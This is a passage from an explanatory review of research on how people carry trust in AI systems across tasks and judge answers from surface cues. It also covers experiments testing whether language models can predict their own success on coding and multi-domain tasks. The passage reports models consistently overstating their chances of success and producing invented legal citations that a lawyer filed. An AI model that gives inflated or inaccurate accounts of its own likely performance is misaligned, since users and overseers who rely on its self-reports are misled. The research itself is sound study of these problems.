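Distrust can also spread to systems that have made no mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

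Everyone in that study had read about a failure, so the difference could partly reflect an already lower opinion of algorithms. In a later study, the researchers told all participants that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. The gap remained, with ratings of 5.44 and 4.77. Participants also thought algorithms were more alike than people were, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers described the algorithms as very different from one another, the gap disappeared.

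Knowing more about AI didn't prevent the effect. People who worked or had trained in technology showed it too, and scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no clear difference. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people with higher AI literacy started out more optimistic about the assistant, even though it was only 30% accurate on one task.

People are sometimes right to treat systems as alike. Two products built on the same language model may make many of the same mistakes, so a failure in one is good evidence about the other. The same failure is much weaker evidence about an algorithm that another state bought from a different supplier.

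*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes a survey experiment designed to test whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. The researchers propose that it does this by lowering people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues cite the paper as having shown this spillover, but its abstract reports no results. They also cite *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), which found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully judged all AIs more harshly. This effect was larger than the effect of one person's behaviour on judgements of all humans. The experiment measured moral judgements, so it is only indirect evidence about trust in accuracy.

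### First impressions and the order of events

A Bayesian who assumes that a system's accuracy is constant will reach the same belief whether three right answers in ten come first or last. People do respond to order, but not always in the same way. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments in which first impressions of an AI system shaped later expectations and reliance, and work on judgements of scientific evidence in which people gave the most weight to the latest result.

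Slow learning alone can give early evidence slightly more weight. Suppose again that a person starts at 80% and sees three right answers in ten, but now moves only half as far from their current belief as Bayes' rule would after each answer. They end at 66.7% if the three right answers come first and 64.6% if they come last. The difference is only two points, so a strong effect of first impressions would need another cause, such as people paying less attention once they have made up their minds.

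Recent failures can have a large effect on trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally rose as people saw that a system was accurate. But in an exploratory analysis, when someone relied on the system and it did worse than they would have done alone, both their trust and their performance fell on the next task. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, ten good questions at the start didn't prevent the loss of trust after five confident errors. They didn't test the same errors at the very beginning, so their results can't show whether early errors do more damage than later ones.

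### Learning without feedback

In the experiments by Biswas and by Dhuliawala and their colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the correct answer much later or not at all. Crabill had already filed his motion when he learned that the cases in it didn't exist.

If the person who starts at 80% uses the assistant ten times but checks only one answer, their confidence will on average fall only to about 75%, even if they are a Bayesian, because the nine unchecked answers provide no evidence. If they instead count all ten answers as successes because they look right, their confidence will rise from 80% to 90%, although only three of the ten were correct.

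Biswas and colleagues point out that some real tasks do provide quick feedback. Code runs or fails, and a user can often see whether a corrected sentence reads well. But this feedback makes it riskier to carry trust over to a task that lacks it. A programmer may learn within an hour how good an assistant is at short scripts, and then ask it about a drug interaction. The programmer's initial trust in the answer will be based on how well the assistant wrote scripts, and if the answer is wrong, there may be no sign of it until someone is harmed.

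## How people judge what a system can do from what they have seen

General trust carries over between tasks to some extent, but people also draw specific conclusions from single answers. These conclusions depend on how closely related two questions seem, how hard the questions look and how the answer sounds.

### Predicting one answer from another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how people judge what a model can do from what they have seen. The function, *b(x | x′, f)*, is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after they have seen its answer to question *x′*. People also generalize this way about one another. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, someone whose friend is finicky about grammar may assume the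 friend is also good at constructing sentences.

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 of them from the MMLU exam and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that are difficult for language models. They collected 18,972 judgments.

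In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the earlier answer was right. This suggests that people's generalizations follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

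According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer about chemistry is likely to change what people expect on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom won't affect what they expect on arithmetic. Wrong answers also have more influence. For random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance that expectations would change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

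### How a more capable model can do worse

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the arithmetic model is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the calculus model can do all mathematics. The user then gives the arithmetic model only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user gives the calculus model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and it gets a third of them wrong.

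In this example from Vafa and colleagues, whether the user is worse off depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts *c*. For every arithmetic question, the arithmetic model scores 1, while the calculus model scores 2 − *c* because it also answers one question of each other kind. The more capable model is the worse choice whenever *c* is above 1.

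Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. For each pair of questions, they combined the belief *b* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A higher *α* gives more weight to the model's wrong answers. Each *α* corresponds to a user who hands over a question only when they think the model's chance of answering correctly is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% for *α* = 1 and 99% for *α* = 99. The table gives the scores for five of the models, and higher is better.

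| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

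The table is weaker evidence for this than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and the rescaling removes the effect of their number, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* over the model's errors. By this measure, people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about the same chance on its own errors. But GPT-4 makes fewer errors, so its users would have encountered fewer of them.

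The gap of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca is also small for scores based on 500 sampled pairs, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. All eight models are long out of date. The calculus example still holds, but the scores don't establish that better models have done worse in practice.

The closest later experiment is in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026). It concerns choices that have no right answer, so it isn't a replication. Participants made decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People's predictions also followed their own choices, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. In the paper's theoretical model,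 bringing an AI's choices closer to human ones can leave people who predict this way worse off, because they respond by handing over too many decisions.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

When people judge one another, they sensibly treat failure on an easy problem as more revealing than failure on a hard one. Suppose strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 10%. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, failing an easy problem lowers the chance that they are strong from 50% to 14%, but failing a hard one lowers it only to 31%. Solving a hard problem raises the chance to 86%, while solving an easy one raises it only to 58%.

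The same reasoning fails when the tasks that are hard for a system differ from those that are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to adults and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The adults got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

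Participants who predicted whether ChatGPT would solve problems relied on how hard those problems were for people. For each 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, their estimate of ChatGPT's chances fell by 3.2 points, compared with 6.5 points when other participants predicted a person's performance. Those judging ChatGPT also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

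Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether experience would correct this. They sorted problems into an easier set, which people got right 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and a harder set, which people got right 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. The best plan was to use people for the easier set and the AI for the harder one. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, with feedback after each, and then chose a plan.

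How the researchers presented the AI affected participants' choices. When it had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for both sets and 55% found the best plan. When they presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for both and 73% found the best plan. Only 117 people took part, and the researchers had picked the success rates to make overuse likely.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a real chatbot for parenting questions. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. The less understandable mistakes lowered trust by 75% more. Afterward, 39% of parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles,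 compared with 49% of those who had seen the more understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, or about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

### When easy errors didn't reduce reliance more

Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected the same pattern but didn't find it in people's reliance on an AI tool (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, presented in April 2026). They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

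More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect about as large as that of two extra errors, so the experiment doesn't rule out that difficulty matters.

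Easy errors lowered people's opinion of AI in general more than hard errors did, according to a questionnaire given before and after the task. A person can therefore think less of AI after a silly mistake and still pay nearly as much to use the tool.

The two groups' experiments also gave people different evidence. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on beliefs, participants saw one success or failure before they updated. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten attempts, arranged roughly by difficulty, with all the errors at one end. They could see where the tool failed, so they had less need to guess from how hard the tasks are for humans. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unfamiliar weaknesses as long as those weaknesses are clear. Someone who has learned that a tool fails on simple diagrams can also bid less on those and more on complex ones, which would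 leave the average bid about the same.

### Peak and consistent performance

Current models still fail at things that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

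The researchers estimated how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries when it answers each question in a family four times. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the result for the family.

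| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Someone who tries Claude Fable 5.2 on one of these questions will probably see a right answer, but in about a quarter of the families, the model would get at least one of the 16 wrong.

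Arithmetic explains part of this gap. If each try had an independent 97.8% chance of success, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does better because its errors cluster on a few questions. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether the testers could do so repeatedly or solve the variants.

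Failure on one question was a weak sign of failure on its close variants. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would have gotten all 16 tries right in 77.4% of families. It actually did so in 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A user who concludes from one error that the model can't do that kind of task will therefore often be wrong, and the model may also fail on a close variant of a question the user has seen it get right.

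Kelly and colleagues also compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question and found a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest for people.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these figures don't describe everyday use. With ordinary questions, the correlation might not be negative. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written and still failed many of them.

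### Cues that come with every answer

Without a list of a system's weak spots, users often judge an answer by how it reads. A cue such as a detailed explanation is useful only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

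Suppose an assistant gives a detailed explanation with 90% of its right answers about code and 30% of its wrong ones. If half its answers about code are right, a detailed explanation raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 75%. On legal questions, the assistant may give a detailed explanation 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The explanation is then no evidence that the answer is right, but a user who learned to trust such explanations when asking about code will still expect a 75% chance that it is.

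Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from token probabilities that participants couldn't see. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025).

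| Model and questions | AUROC: model's confidence | AUROC: people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exam | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exam | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance, so most of the information in the model's confidence didn't reach them through the text. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the model's confidence, and on the exam questions they were mostly too high. But the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the exam questions right, and participants may have expected its usual accuracy.

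In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's explanations. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when the model only stated its answer and how sure it was. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

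People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a system that words its answers honestly, and it requires the model's confidence to be reliable in the domain. Participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate.

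In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't check how often right answers contained such doubts, so the figures don't show whose doubts are more informative. But the figures do suggest that people who trust a model unless it hedges would miss most of the errors made by each company's models.

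Many systems now also display a summary of their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages people to generalize from success at a narrow task to broad competence. The steps look like human thought, so users may credit the system with general understanding, although the steps don't always match how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random, but they don't test the effect on generalization. Visible steps can also help users who know the domain well enough to check them.

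### When people learn that the confidence is wrong

A system's stated confidence is the cue most directly meant to help users decide when to rely on an answer. If that confidence is wrong in a new domain, one remedy is to warn users. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 252 people who identified American cities from photographs. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

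Among the half of participants who received no help, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. People with this AI followed wrong advice more often than people with the well-calibrated AI, and its suggestions improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the other group.

The other half learned at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and then got feedback on ten practice photographs. With this help, 74% recognized the overconfidence. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, not reliably more than the 7.2 points without help.

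Trust also fell further than it should have. Participants with help rated the overconfident AI's accuracy lower than those without help, although it was right 70% of the time in both groups. An ideal user would have subtracted ten points from the AI's stated confidence and kept trusting its predictions as much as 70% accuracy warranted. The warning may have made this harder because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

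The warning about the underconfident AI gave the opposite example, an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Trust in the underconfident AI's accuracy fell too, so people seem to have treated any miscalibration as a sign of general unreliability. Everyone who got the warning also got feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what the warning would have done alone.

### Consultants working with GPT-4

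*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in September 2023) reports a preregistered trial of GPT-4 with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants doing tasks from their own field. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those who did not. On a task outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

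The final version, in Organization Science (2026), adds that AI can help with one task and harm another "with a seemingly similar level of difficulty". So the difficulty of a task was a poor guide to whether GPT-4 would help, and professional experience didn't reliably protect the consultants from a wrong answer.

These figures measure the quality of the work but don't show why the consultants went wrong. The consultants may have generalized from earlier successes with GPT-4, found its text convincing or skipped checking it to save effort. The size of the loss also depends on the task the researchers chose. A current model may handle that task easily and fail on another, so 19 points isn't an estimate of today's risk.

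### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who file invented citations may be trusting a system because it did well on other tasks. The best evidence comes from one of these lawyers, Crabill, who blamed ChatGPT's earlier correct answers to simpler questions, along with how accurate the citations looked. But he gave that explanation afterward, when he had good reason to make the mistake look understandable, and we can't tell from it whether he would have checked the citations if ChatGPT had never answered the simpler questions.

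The evidence in Matthew Reeves's case is weaker. He used the tools for questions about diet before he used them for legal research, but that doesn't show that the first use led to the second. He might have tried them for legal work anyway because of their convenience or general reputation.

Both cases are consistent with carry-over, and Crabill's includes some direct testimony of it, but neither proves it. The public also hears about such cases only when something goes wrong. A lawyer who tried a chatbot on recipes, moved on to case law and then checked every citation would not appear in the news. To measure the effect of earlier tasks, researchers have to assign them at random, as Biswas and colleagues did.

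The look of the citations alone could explain Crabill's mistake, without any trust carried over from other tasks. A legal citation has a fixed form, with the names of the parties, a volume, a page and a year. A language model can reproduce that form equally well for real and invented cases, so a citation's appearance is no evidence that the case exists.

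## Tests of whether models can predict their own success

A user deciding whether to give a model a task needs advance self-prediction, the model's estimate of its chance of success before it attempts the task. Confidence stated after an answer can help the user decide whether to accept it, but by then the attempt has already used time and money. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as editing files, may also have done damage.

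Suppose a user gains 1 unit when a model succeeds and loses 9 when it fails. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success *p* satisfies *p* > 9(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 90%. If the model predicts a 95% chance of success but succeeds 70% of the time, a user who trusts the prediction will delegate and lose 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 units per task on average.

Confidence before an attempt also rests on different information from confidence afterward. A model that has finished can reread its answer and look for mistakes, but beforehand it has only the task and what it has learned about its own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early estimate made in advance, though for short answers rather than long tasks. Such estimates are harder to measure in reasoning models because they can solve a short problem in hidden reasoning before they reply, in which case the "prediction"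 is a judgment of a finished answer.

### Predicting success on programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on whether language models can predict their own success. In the first, they showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They switched reasoning off and had the models attempt the tasks separately from making the estimates. They warned the models in the prompt that wrongly predicting success would lead to "a very costly mistake".

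Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, as measured by AUROC. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and also seemed to rank the tasks better. Neither trend appeared in the Llama or GPT models, though several of them ranked the tasks better than most Claude models did.

### Nine contracts in a row

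In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in sequence, each for a Python task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result of any task it attempted. It could still see its earlier contracts, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers used 271 tasks that every model in the original test had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They covered all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. Perfect predictions would earn 50 cents per contract.

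By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profit had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above the true rate of 50%.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. Suppose a model can do half the tasks it is offered, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It gives estimates above 80% to 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't. If it accepts every task, it earns nothing on average. If it accepts only those with estimates above 80%, it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract offered. Its AUROC is the same in both cases because its estimates are the same.

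To check whether the models' choices made sense given their own estimates, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off above which each model accepted. They allowed the cut-off to depend on the model's profit so far, *w*. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At a cut-off *p*, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

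Here *u*(*w*) is the value the model places on a profit of *w* dollars. If the cut-off is 80% when profit is zero, and we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then *u*(−1) = −4, so the model acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which partly offset their inflated estimates.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational choices given their estimates, but that the choices were poor because the estimates were too high. The consistent cut-offs support this, but the models gave each estimate and decision in the same short reply, so some consistency is unsurprising. The researchers also report that every model preferred more profit to less, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1. A model that maximized expected profit would have used a cut-off of 50%. The risk aversion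 may have come from the prompt, which told models to decline contracts they weren't confident about.

### Estimates during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one because of a technical difficulty. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real code repository. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The first estimate came after one tool call, so it wasn't quite made in advance.

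All ten model configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early because they gained confidence faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence became high on both. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so the results may overstate or understate the problem in current models.

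*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after the work on 100 harder software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model made the estimates. Before the work, it could read the repository but couldn't run or change any code. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch, either in the ordinary way or with instructions to look for bugs first.

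| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after a search for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
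| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's average estimate of its success rate was 99% before the work and 77% afterward, but its actual success rate was 22%. A user deciding what to delegate would have learned almost nothing from the estimate made before the work.

For all three models, estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, although the estimating agent had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that it could find a required setting without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch,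 the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. Estimates from Gemini and Claude fell more for bad patches, though this difference could be due to chance.

Doubts that arose during the work were a poor reason to stop. Claude's average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell by a similar amount whether the task succeeded or failed. In the earlier study, the Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked. Those models estimated their own success, while here a separate agent made the estimates from the record. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause of the opposite trends is unclear.

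A second opinion from another model wouldn't have helped much either. For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed beforehand on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### MIRROR's eight domains

Both studies tested only programming, so they can't show whether a model that misjudges its chances of success at programming also does so in other domains. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) covers eight domains: arithmetic, logic, factual recall, language, social reasoning, spatial reasoning, time and procedures. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 5,000 questions and four levels, which range from judging answers in one domain to acting on knowledge of one's own weak domains. Wang tested 16 models, but not all of them at every level.

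At the first level, Wang measured confidence in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

- **Betting:** the model answers and stakes 1 to 10 points on being right.
- **Skipping:** it can answer for 3 points if right and −1 if wrong, or skip the question for 1 point.
- **Choosing:** it picks a harder or an easier question, with more to gain and lose on the harder one.
- **Using tools:** it can use a calculator or a search engine, ask an expert, or flag the question for review.
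- **Answering freely:** the researcher counts hedges and caveats in an ordinary reply.

To decide whether to skip a question, a model needs something close to an advance estimate of its chance of answering correctly. If that chance is *p*, answering earns 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 on average, so the model should skip when *p* is below 50%. Bets are harder to interpret. A stake of *w* earns *w*(2*p* − 1) on average, so the best bet is 10 when *p* is above 50% and 1 when it is below. A model that bets 7 isn't necessarily reporting a 70% chance, yet Wang used the bets as probabilities to calculate calibration error.

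The five measures often differed on which questions were hard. The average rank correlation between measures ranged from −0.06 to 0.36 across the eight models with enough data. Cacioli had also found that confidence in one format poorly predicted confidence in another.

Wang's main measure at this level, the MIRROR gap, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely. It averages 0.170. Wang takes it as evidence of overconfidence because it is positive for every model, but an absolute difference can't be negative, and the calculation doesn't include the models' confidence.

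### Transfer between domains

The second level concerns tasks that appear to belong to one domain but also require another. For example, a model that is weak at arithmetic should be less confident about a scheduling task that involves difficult sums. Wang's transfer index is

$$TII=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\bigl|\rho_c\bigr|$$

where *ρ_c* is the rank correlation, across tasks, between the model's accuracy in the hidden domain and its confidence on the task, measured in way *c*. *C* is the set of measures with enough data. Eleven models, each given about 150 tasks, scored between 0.019 and 0.175. Wang concludes that self-knowledge does not meaningfully cross domain boundaries.

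The index can't support such a broad conclusion. It ignores the sign of the correlation, so a model that is more confident where it is weaker can score as well as one that is less confident there. With 150 tasks, random numbers would average about 0.065, and four of the models scored between 0.019 and 0.068. The index also doesn't compare confidence with success on the transfer tasks. A model that is weak at hard arithmetic may be justified in its confidence about a scheduling task that needs only easy sums.

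### Tasks that combine two domains

At the third level, models predicted in advance whether they would succeed at a task that required two domains. If a model has an 80% chance on one part and a 70% chance on the other, and the two are independent, its chance of getting both right is only 56%. Wang measured the extra error on combined tasks as

$$CCE=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Bigl(\bigl|\hat p_{ab}-Acc_{ab}\bigr|-\bigl|\hat p_a-Acc_a\bigr|\Bigr)$$

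Here *T* is the set of tasks, *p̂_ab* and *Acc_ab* are the predicted and actual accuracy on the combined task, and *p̂_a* and *Acc_a* are the same for its main domain alone. If a model predicts 80% accuracy on combined tasks but gets 40%, and predicts 70% in the main domain but gets 60%, its extra error is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Scores ranged from 0.500 to 0.943 in a first version with about 25 tasks, and from 0.434 to 0.758 in a second with 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of domains. These figures may exaggerate the failure. If a combined task is scored only as right or wrong, as the formula suggests, *Acc_ab* is 1 or 0 for each task. A model that correctly estimates a 50% chance of success every time will be off by 0.5 on every task, and could score 0.5 without being miscalibrated.

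The averages are better evidence. In the second version, every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%, so all were overconfident by at least 19 points. The error also varied by pair of domains. Social reasoning had the highest error of all when combined with language (0.728) and the lowest when combined with procedures (0.216), so a single figure for a domain wouldn't have predicted how the models did on its combinations.

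### Acting on known weaknesses

The fourth level covers whether models use what they know about themselves. In one experiment, feedback about a domain had almost no effect on most models' later bets there compared with an unrelated domain. The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with parts from two domains. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The model could attempt each part, use a tool or defer. Its confident failure rate is

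$$CFR=\frac{\text{weak-domain parts attempted and wrong}}{\text{all weak-domain parts}}$$

| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no information about itself | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| It also gets instructions to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside software enforces routing based on the scores | 0.143 |

Telling models their own scores did not reduce confident failures. Adding instructions reduced them somewhat, by more than chance could explain, although the paper's abstract attributes improvement only to outside control.

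The large drop from routing is mostly due to how confident failure is defined. A part sent elsewhere can't count as a confident failure, even if the tool or person who receives it gets it wrong. In another analysis, where the software sent away every weak-domain part, the rate was zero for all 16 models. It would also be zero for a system that sent everything to a person.

Whether routing improves the final results depends on how good the helper is. In one test, people and tools were right on 50.2% of the parts sent to them. Wang estimates that routing to helpers about that good would raise overall success from 37% to 47%, with about half the parts sent away.

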